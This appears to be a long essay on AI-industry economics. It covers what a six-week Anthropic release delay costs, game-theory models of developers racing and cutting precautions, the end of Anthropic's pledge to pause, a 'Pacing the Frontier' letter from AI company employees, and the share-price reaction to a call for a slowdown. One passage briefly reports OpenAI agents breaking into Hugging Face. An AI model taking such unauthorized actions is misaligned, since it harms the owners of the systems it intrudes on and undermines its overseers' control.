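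Developers order computing power long before they know exactly what they will do with it. Anthropic typically buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so in 2025 it ordered much of what it is using during the delay. It now has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026.

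The company cannot cancel most of these orders just because it decides to slow down. Sean (2026) explained in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it. It owes $121.3 billion of that to Google, which released Neon, and would still have to pay for any Google chips it left idle.

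If the $70.7 billion fell due evenly over the year, six weeks would cost about $8.2 billion. A six-week delay that left a tenth of the capacity idle would then waste about $800 million. The real waste is probably lower because Anthropic can use the chips for smaller experiments, testing and customers. It can't get idle hours back, but six weeks is only about 2% of a five-year lease.

Anthropic can probably afford to lose six weeks, but the extra year or two that Amodei would like for safety research would be much harder to finance unless current models kept sales growing. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year. At that rate, the five deals alone would cost more than twice its revenue. Anthropic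 wrote in its S-1 that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for what it has ordered.

The commitments therefore give even a management that would prefer to wait a reason to hurry. To keep the option of a long slowdown, a developer would have to order less or pay more for contracts it could cancel. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that about 80% of Anthropic's earlier total of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, so the company might be able to reduce the remaining fifth or so.

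### Two companies that waited before ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it to the public, partly because it did not want to speed up AI development, as it explained in March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the service had an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months later. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023.

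Google described a conversational model called Meena in 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in 2021, but kept both from the general public. The models could produce false or offensive answers, which might have damaged Google's reputation. Two of the researchers behind them, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, grew frustrated with this caution and left in 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character.AI. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, only after ChatGPT had become famous. In 2024 it reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought both men back.

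Both companies recovered much of what they had lost, though the technical gap proved easier to close than the gap in public habits. Google had the top model on Artificial Analysis' index this October, and slightly more firms on Ramp now pay Anthropic than OpenAI. Among the general public, neither has displaced ChatGPT, which OpenAI says has 1.2 billion weekly users.

In 2022 Anthropic was a small company with much less computing power than OpenAI, and an early Claude might have attracted little attention, so we can't conclude that Anthropic gave up ChatGPT's success by waiting. But the cases show that losses from waiting can be very uneven over time. Google and Anthropic seemed to lose almost nothing for several months, and then a rival created a new market within weeks. Even OpenAI had not expected so many users. An average such as 16% of revenue does not show this risk.

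In 2022 they were holding back a kind of product that most people had never used, whereas Anthropic already sells models and is late only with the next ones. Google could also live on its advertising profits while it caught up, but Anthropic has no second business to support it.

Shazeer and De Freitas are the best-known example of researchers leaving a cautious company, but two departures are little evidence of how common this is. Other staff leave because they think AI companies are not cautious enough. The Los Angeles Times reported that an Anthropic employee resigned in September and said AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. Anthropic could lose people for either reason, and the more than 100 employees it has moved to safety work are an obvious group to watch. Experienced researchers are hard to replace, so departures are among the losses most likely to grow over time.

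### Influence over other developers

Amodei has long argued that a successful, careful company can pull its rivals towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though it works to some extent for others. He also acknowledges that a careful company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

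The evidence for this is mainly his own account, and he has reason to value Anthropic's lead. OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators fits his theory, but it is weak evidence that rivals would copy a delay, because admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run. OpenAI's repairs after the review by METR and Redwood Research suggest that these reviewers also have influence, though neither sells a frontier model.

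Anthropic's quiet restraint in 2022 did little to slow other developers. A public delay by a company with a leading model has a better chance of setting an example. If Amodei is right about influence, the best time for a company to give up some of its lead is while it still has one. A developer that always protected its lead to stay influential would never use that influence for the most important kind of restraint, which also requires the greatest sacrifice.

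### What a developer gains by waiting

A slower developer may avoid accidents that would cost it more than the delay. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst lists legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers as possible results of a safety failure. Suppose a delay costs a company $2 billion and a serious incident would cost it $20 billion. The delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of an incident by ten percentage points. Nobody knows the true figures. The company would also bear only part of the damage from a very large accident, so counting only its own losses undervalues prevention.

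There is good evidence that incidents disrupt development. OpenAI's two training pauses together lasted more than half as long as Anthropic's planned delay, and OpenAI could not choose when they happened. The evidence that a delay prevents incidents is much weaker. Anthropic's 18,000 security fixes probably helped, but the company might have made many of them without the delay.

Customers may also trust a careful company more. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly in the first half of 2026, even though it was withholding Mythos for most of that time. Restraint evidently didn't drive away a noticeable amount of business, but the growth doesn't show that restraint attracted any. Anthropic's models were also good at coding, and OpenRouter's explanation for Google's gains suggests that many customers choose models for their performance.

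Amodei says that Anthropic has approached thousands of potential recruits and that many of those who joined did so because of its responsible practices. This is plausible, since some researchers care deeply about safety. But he gives no figures, and people who have just accepted a job have reason to praise their employer. It would help to know how many candidates with offers from both Anthropic and a rival chose each company, before and after the delay.

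Safety research can also produce better products. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, trained simulated robots by asking people which of two attempts looked better. OpenAI later used a similar method to make its language models follow instructions. In 2022, it found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method also helped make ChatGPT possible. This is strong evidence that safety work can have commercial benefits, but they took about five years to appear, and competitors benefited too because the researchers had published their method. The method also sped up the race between AI developers, which many of the researchers worried about.

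Anthropic may benefit more quickly from its misuse classifiers, because improving them lets it resume general releases of new frontier models sooner.

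## Why rivals keep racing even when each would prefer a slower pace

In September, Amodei and Altman both said that AI developers should slow down. By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a stronger model. Both men may still have meant what they said, because a company controls only its own speed, and what it gains or loses by slowing down depends on whether its rivals do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, can show when companies that all want a slower pace will race anyway.

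### Two simple games

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for future profits worth 100. At equal speed they get 50 each. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 80 and the slower developer gets 20. Racing can also cause a disaster that wipes out both developers' profits, with a chance of 10% if one races and 20% if both do. Multiplying each share by the chance of avoiding disaster gives the expected profits below, with A's first.

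| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| A races | 72, 18 | 40, 40 |

A earns more by racing whether B slows down (72 instead of 50) or races (40 instead of 18). The same is true for B, so both race and earn 40 each, although they would have earned 50 each by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to slow down do little good, because each company would want to break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

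Now suppose racing is much more dangerous, with a 40% chance of disaster if one company races and 50% if both do.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 50, 50 | 12, 48 |
| A races | 48, 12 | 25, 25 |

A now does slightly better by slowing down if B does too (50 instead of 48), but still does better by racing if B races (25 instead of 12). This is an assurance game, in which each company will slow down if it is confident enough that the other will. With these numbers, A has to be about 87% sure that B will slow down. A needs less confidence if it thinks racing is more dangerous. If the chances of disaster were 60% and 70%, it would only have to be 28% sure.

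The choice to race also depends on how much a company expects to gain by racing alone. In this example, a company stops wanting to race against a slower rival once it puts the danger of doing so above 37.5%. That threshold would rise to 47% if a lone racer could take 95 of the 100, and fall to 17% if it could take only 60. Someone who thinks the first company to build superintelligence will take nearly everything will therefore accept more danger than someone who thinks several companies will share the market.

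When the risk is high enough, a company won't race even if its rival does. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50% if one company races and 85% if both do. A company whose rival is racing would get 7.5 by joining in and 10 by holding back, so both slow down even without assurance that the other will.

The companies may also disagree about the danger. If B believes the figures in the first table, it will race whatever A does. A may believe the figures in the second, but if it knows what B thinks, it will race too, because it expects 25 from racing and only 12 from slowing down. The argument over whether the danger is overstated therefore affects even companies that have made up their minds. A may do more to slow the race by convincing B that the danger is real than by promising to slow down.

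Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China face an assurance game over superintelligence, which they call a trust dilemma. If the technology is powerful enough to be worth racing for, it is also powerful enough to provoke a war or escape its makers' control, so its power is a reason to fear the race as well as to join it. This is a good argument against assuming a prisoner's dilemma, but it will persuade only governments that believe superintelligence is dangerous as well as powerful, and a government can easily doubt the danger.

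*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies would cooperate more readily if they trusted one another, shared the benefits of cooperation and the harm from its failure, and had little to gain by cheating or to lose if another company cheated. Most of these conditions correspond to numbers in the tables. For example, raising the 12 that a company gets when its rival cheats would reduce the trust it needs to cooperate.

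### How competition reduces precautions

In the tables, a developer can only race or slow down. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets it choose how many precautions to take. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

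A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Amodei's fear that an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first is a form of enmity in this sense. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is large, the teams' capabilities are usually far apart, so skipping precautions seldom changes who wins.

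Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, because it now beats a leading rival that was ahead by less than ε. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
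- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n. This gives s = μ/(ne), or s = 1 if μ/(ne) is more than 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level s of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both were completely safe. If e falls to 0.5, both teams choose s = 1 and the chance of disaster falls to zero. Adding teams raises the risk considerably. With five teams and e = 1, each would choose s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

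Companies could reduce enmity by sharing the winner's profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a promise by developers to share extremely large profits. A company that will receive some of its rival's profits has less reason to take risks to win.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can become more reckless when they know more. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams with μ = 1.

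| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, its safety level is only 0.1. This result is uncomfortable for the AI industry, where the leading companies' released models are close together in public rankings.

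But teams in this model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to what others do. The model also assumes that one team wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI having won a race. Safety always slows a team down in the model, but some real safety research has improved products. The model's percentages are therefore not forecasts. Its more useful finding is that the danger grows with the number of teams, their hostility to each other and the closeness of the race, though Armstrong and colleagues note that extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot.

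### What changes when rivals can respond

Real developers watch one another and can change speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies interested only in profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race), while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, and it can happen only when the more capable company is ahead of safety research. Each company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's advances.

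In the simplest version, the risk per unit of time is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. This gives two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which equal 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

Below 0.5, both companies prefer racing together to slowing down together, because their profits grow fast enough to make up for the risk. Neither would gain from an agreement to slow down, though others who would suffer in a disaster might want one. Between 0.5 and 1, both would rather slow down together, but each will race if its rival is certain to. This is an assurance game, so they could end up either racing or slowing down together. Above 1, racing whatever happens is no longer a stable outcome. Even a leader whose rival never slows down gains by slowing to the pace of safety research for a short time before racing again.

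The companies no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. If both would gain from slowing down together, they can keep doing so, because each can respond to cheating by racing. This threat works only if the rival discovers cheating quickly. With a constant risk of 0.9, permanent joint restraint is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit under the formulas. A company that secretly races gets about 0.34 if its rival immediately notices and races too, but about 0.42 if the rival never notices. Cheating is therefore worthwhile if it stays secret long enough.

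This is a serious problem for AI companies because they use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. A suggestion Musk made in September could make it worse. He thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Rivals would then see less of what each company had built and take longer to notice cheating. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing itself encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. A race could therefore remove the openness and cooperation needed to end it.

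Armstrong and colleagues found that information can increase the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps companies cooperate. The results are compatible because a company that knows a rival is close behind is tempted to cut corners if there is no agreement to protect, but has a reason to keep an agreement if it knows the rival has kept it too. An embedded evaluator could in principle confirm that a developer had kept to an agreed speed without revealing how good its unreleased model was. METR's heavily redacted findings at Anthropic suggest that companies will resist sharing even this much, at least if it exposes their research.

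If safety research is already too far behind, the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model never stops, because it would give up too much growth while waiting and its existing models would remain dangerous anyway. Faster safety research could help companies slow down as well as make their models safer. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example above, the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a risk of 0.9 becomes high enough to rule out permanent racing. But if the risk starts near zero and grows with the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain stable however fast safety research goes.

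This work makes Google's rapid releases this autumn harder to interpret. Even in the outcome where both companies end up slowing down, the one behind races until it catches up. A rival's speed during Anthropic's delay would therefore not be enough to establish whether it will keep racing after it catches up.

Both companies in the model know the risk, whereas real developers disagree about it. There are also more than two real developers, and each additional one makes an agreement harder to verify.

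Researchers have studied similar choices in a simple experimental game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a version in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round, for nine rounds on average. Unsafe development is 50% faster but adds to the chance that the company will lose everything at the end. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies that are always safe get 59 points each. If one is always safe and the other always unsafe, the safe company gets 5.4 and the unsafe one gets 121.6, before accounting for its risk of losing everything. If companies could only be always safe or always unsafe, both would be unsafe when the maximum risk of losing everything was below about 51%, and both would be safe when it was above 92%. Between those levels, either outcome would be stable.

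These thresholds are very high partly because a company's carelessness ruins only that company. A safe rival keeps only its 5.4 points, so it is hardly better off for having been careful. The experiment's main finding was that falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. Similarly, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the weak team gambles because it has little chance of winning otherwise. But a game played for points is very different from a board's decision about whether to postpone a training run.

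### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise to stop on its own if necessary. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, originally required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

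The company dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

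Three narrower commitments depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
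| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The commitment to match careful competitors is what one would expect from a company in an assurance game. But it no longer binds Anthropic if even one competitor lacks a strong safety argument. None of the three commitments would make Anthropic delay in a close race against a careless rival, when a pause would set it back most.

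The two commitments to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model meets that definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if the overall pace of AI progress doubled and the automation of research was a plausible cause. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which is close to this second test, but those tasks are narrower than overall progress. Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, which it admits has been difficult to define.

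*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an advocate of the change who took "significant responsibility" for it, argues that the old pledge was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic could have said directly that its promise depended on others. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thought the company was giving up on hard commitments but appreciated its honesty about it.

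The critics are right that something important changed, because a company in an assurance game needs a reason to believe that its rival will slow down, and a firm pledge to pause could have supplied one. But Anthropic could revise its pledge when competition became inconvenient, so the pledge gave rivals little assurance even before the rewrite. The rewrite also doesn't show which game the companies are in, because Anthropic would have reason to drop an unconditional promise in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game where it doubted that the others would follow.

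OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also taken competitors into account in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and remain more protective than that developer. It began rewriting the framework in August 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 treated many of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them.

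Such provisions are reasonable for each company, since one developer's strict rules can't contain a danger that another has already released. But together they make the least careful developer more influential. If it lowers its standards and a second company follows, a third can cite both to justify doing the same.

Anthropic's delay in November went further than its promises. Many competitors were close behind, and nothing suggests that all of them had strong safety arguments. Under its policy, Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. A simple prisoner's dilemma does not easily explain a short delay that rivals don't match, but the delay resembles the brief slowdown that Fudenberg and Koh expect from a leader who thinks the risk is high. It would also make sense if Anthropic lost very little by delaying.

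### The July 2026 letter

On July 28, twelve days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They said that AI could create a much better future but that this was not guaranteed, and warned that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*).

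The signatories included Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list, in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day there were 1,224, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

The letter asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, but it did not commit anyone to slowing down. That request is sensible for people in an assurance game, who would slow down if others did but currently have no reliable way to check whether others have.

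But people in a prisoner's dilemma would have signed the letter too. In the first table, A would like B to slow down even while A intends to race, because A's profits would rise from 40 to 72. A company gives up almost nothing by endorsing a slowdown, so an endorsement is weak evidence of what the company would do. The letter is better evidence about employees. Hundreds of them signed a public statement that progress might need to slow, and almost a quarter of the signatories chose to stay anonymous, perhaps because they feared the consequences. Their employers would find it harder to break an agreement to slow down if many of the people who would have to do the work wanted to keep the agreement.

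### Whether competition can encourage restraint

Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a careful company's practices partly to compete for recruits, would counter the pressure to keep racing. He thinks customers and the press sometimes reward good practices too. When one company publishes safety techniques, others can also adopt them, and public analyses of risk help society oversee all the companies. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He accepts that commercial pressure for a race to the bottom is "very real", but thinks the opposite pressure is strong and underestimated.

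The model in *To regulate or not* (2019) can make part of this argument precise. Developers share each round's sales in proportion to their speed, but customers may find out that a developer has been unsafe and stop using its products. Suppose two developers compete for sales worth 100 and the unsafe one is 1.5 times as fast. The unsafe developer gets 60 and the safe one gets 40, but the safe one also spends 10 on precautions. If customers find out, the safe developer gets all 100 in sales. With a 25% chance of this, each expects to earn 45. With a higher chance, safety pays better than carelessness, at least while the rival remains careless.

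The calculation works well for a practice such as protecting customers' data, because a breach is easy to recognise and customers have a direct interest in avoiding it. It works less well for speed, because customers don't normally punish a company for releasing a better model early, and the recent spending on Google's models suggests that many reward it. An industry that moves too fast may also harm people who never bought anything from the company responsible.

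A safety technique is also easier for rivals to copy than a delay. Once Anthropic has published a way to detect misuse, a rival can adopt it without repeating all the research, but a company that copies a six-week delay loses six weeks too. Rivals can gain customers by not slowing down while Anthropic waits, which they can't do by ignoring a good misuse detector.

thezvi has a broader objection. Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence others, so its efforts encourage them to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He also doubts some of the evidence from recruitment. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice for that reason, and the companies they turned down then overestimate how much it matters. This usually does no harm if the practice is good, but it weakens the case that recruitment rewards real restraint.

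The best recent example of one developer copying another is OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that the promise came on September 12, the day Amodei's essay was published. It required OpenAI to give up much less than a delay would have. OpenAI may also have already wanted to do it, since Altman said the company had been discussing the pace of development for weeks.

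If a rival adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait, that would be a little more evidence of a race to the top on speed, but the wait takes so little research time that the rival might adopt it mainly for the publicity. OpenAI's training pauses don't count, because its own security failures caused them. The evidence would be much better if a competitor postponed a major training run after Anthropic's delay, when it was ready to start and no law or incident of its own required it to wait. Evaluators would need to see the original schedule and confirm that the company hadn't moved its researchers and chips to an equally fast project. If several companies did this and accepted a real loss, the case for a race to the top on speed would be strong. If they copy Anthropic's evaluators and security measures over the next year but none of its delays, competition will have improved how they build AI without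 slowing them down.

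## How a slowdown reaches share prices

A developer's decision to train models later, or to train fewer of them, can lower the share prices of companies that don't train models. Developers order computing power long in advance, and other companies borrow and build to supply it. If investors come to expect less training, they also expect fewer orders for chips and memory, fewer new data centres and less income to repay the suppliers' debt, and they sell their shares before any of this happens.

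### Who builds the computing power

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta do much of the building. In October they forecast that their capital expenditure (capex), mainly for data centres and chips, would total $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares this with their July forecasts.

| Company | July forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 | Share of October total |
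|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $220 billion | 30% |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | 27% |
| Microsoft | $175 billion | $170 billion | 23% |
| Meta | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | 19% |

Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027 and leave them with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle already issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

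Some of this building relies on promises from developers, such as Anthropic's commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Smaller firms such as CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, depend more heavily on such customers. They also have to finance the data centres and secure the equipment themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* points out.

Some suppliers and investors also own shares in the developers. *Tech-Aktien stürzen ab* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to invest up to $30 billion in OpenAI and up to $10 billion in Anthropic. These investments come to less than 1% of Nvidia's market value in September, so its share price depends far more on chip sales. The Japanese group SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, has much more to lose if OpenAI's value falls.

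A small change in expected demand can have a large effect on companies further back in the supply chain. Suppose a chipmaker can produce 100 chips a year and plans to expand to 130, so it needs machines to make another 30. If it lowers its target to 120, it will sell about 8% fewer chips than planned but order a third fewer machines.

### The first trading day after Amodei's essay

Amodei called for a slower pace on Saturday, September 12, so most investors could first react on Monday, September 14. The closing figures in the table come from *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (郑, 2026), *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026), *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026), *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (RTTNews, 2026) and the Los Angeles Times.

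| Share or index | Business | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% | 郑 |
| AMD | AI chips | −4.4% | 郑 |
| Intel | Processors | −6% | Los Angeles Times |
| Micron | Memory | −5.3% | 郑 |
| SK Hynix | Memory | down more than 6% | Sunil |
| Samsung Electronics | Memory and electronics | down more than 4% | Sunil |
| ASML | Machines for making chips | −7.3% | 郑 |
| SoftBank | Investor in OpenAI | −10.7% | Choe |
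| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Chip companies | −5.9% | RTTNews |
| Dow Jones U.S. Software Index | Software companies | +3.3% | RTTNews |

Nvidia had the smallest percentage loss in the table, but the loss came to $176.6 billion because the company is so large. Shares of companies that supply electricity and power equipment to data centres fell too. GE Vernova was down 8% and Constellation Energy 5.4% in the morning, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026).

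The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost only 0.5%, and more of its members rose than fell. Software companies such as Intuit and Adobe were among those that rose. Their shares had dropped earlier because investors expected AI-powered competitors to take their customers, and slower AI development would give them more time to adapt.

### Why the large cloud companies held up better

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all rose between 1% and 2% that morning, although they are among the biggest spenders on AI. Amazon fell about 1.6%. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported an explanation from Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson. He said that if AI keeps improving quickly, the cloud companies will go on building data centres, and if it doesn't, they can stop adding capacity and earn money from what they have.

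Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic. Amazon kept using the warehouses it already had, and its cash flow rose sharply. The builders and equipment makers would have lost business without getting that benefit. Nvidia is in their position because it earns most of its money when customers add chips and much less when they keep using old ones.

Microsoft's accounts suggest the size of this effect. In the quarter to September it spent $45.2 billion on capex and had $18.63 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. If it had spent 10% less, its free cash flow could have been up to 24% higher, and its suppliers would have lost about $4.5 billion of sales.

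Dan Ives, another technology analyst, gave a different reason some of these companies might benefit. If OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, Meta and other developers can use the time to catch up. Google could too, since it trains frontier models and also rents out computing power.

Closing prices broadly fit both explanations. The S&P 500's communication services sector, which includes Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.79%, while its technology sector fell 1.67%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

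### Separating the essay from the day's other news

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. They first use past prices to measure how closely the share follows the market. Then they subtract the return that the market would predict from the actual return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Beta (β) is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves 1%. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move, and it is usually close to zero.

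AMD's beta is about 1.79, according to International Business Times' *AMD Stock Sinks 5.94% to $485.46*. The S&P 500 fell 0.48% on September 14, so AMD's expected fall was 1.79 × 0.48%, or 0.86%. It fell 4.4%, an abnormal return of about −3.5%.

A researcher would then ask how unusual that is. For AMD, it isn't very unusual. The shares had fallen 3.4% four days earlier, and they were still up 141% for the year. The semiconductor index is better evidence, because one company's good or bad day affects it less. Even if the index normally moved twice as much as the market, a researcher would have expected it to fall only about 1%, which leaves almost 5% to explain.

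These calculations probably understate the essay's effect a little. Nvidia makes up a large part of the S&P 500, so subtracting the market's return also subtracts some of the reaction to the essay.

A harder problem is that an abnormal return reflects all the news that affected a share more than the market, and there was plenty of other news. Saudi Arabia had closed an important oil pipeline after an attack, and Brent crude rose to nearly $110 a barrel in the morning before settling at $105.68. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time in nearly three years. The Business Times' *US stocks* reported that traders saw a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise interest rates that Wednesday. Higher interest rates reduce what investors will pay for companies that promise large profits many years from now, as AI companies do.

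RTTNews attributed the market's overall movements that day largely to oil. That is plausible for the S&P 500, but oil and interest rates don't easily explain why chip shares fell nearly 6% while software shares rose 3%. Higher rates should have hurt software companies too, since they also depend on distant profits, and the ten-year yield ended the day almost back at Friday's level. Some of the gap may have been software shares rebounding after several bad days, but a change in expectations about AI is the simplest explanation for most of it.

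SoftBank's fall is harder to interpret because Altman had also said over the weekend that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027, which would delay a large payday for SoftBank. Its shares might have fallen sharply even if nobody had called for a slowdown.

Nvidia's shares had started falling before the essay was published. They lost 8.3% over the five trading days that ended on September 14, including about 5% in the first four. Some of the selling may have been a response to earlier safety warnings, including an Anthropic researcher's resignation the week before, but investors were also worried that AI shares had become too expensive.

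### Why investors fear slower growth more than a delay

Investors value a company by estimating the cash it will produce and discounting it, so that a dollar counts for less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar due in a year is worth 1/1.10, or about 91 cents today, so a company that receives all its future cash a year later than planned loses about 9% of its value. A six-week delay lowers the value by about 1.1%.

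Slower growth can do much more damage. If a company's cash flow grows at a constant rate forever, a standard formula gives its value:

value = cash flow / (r − g)

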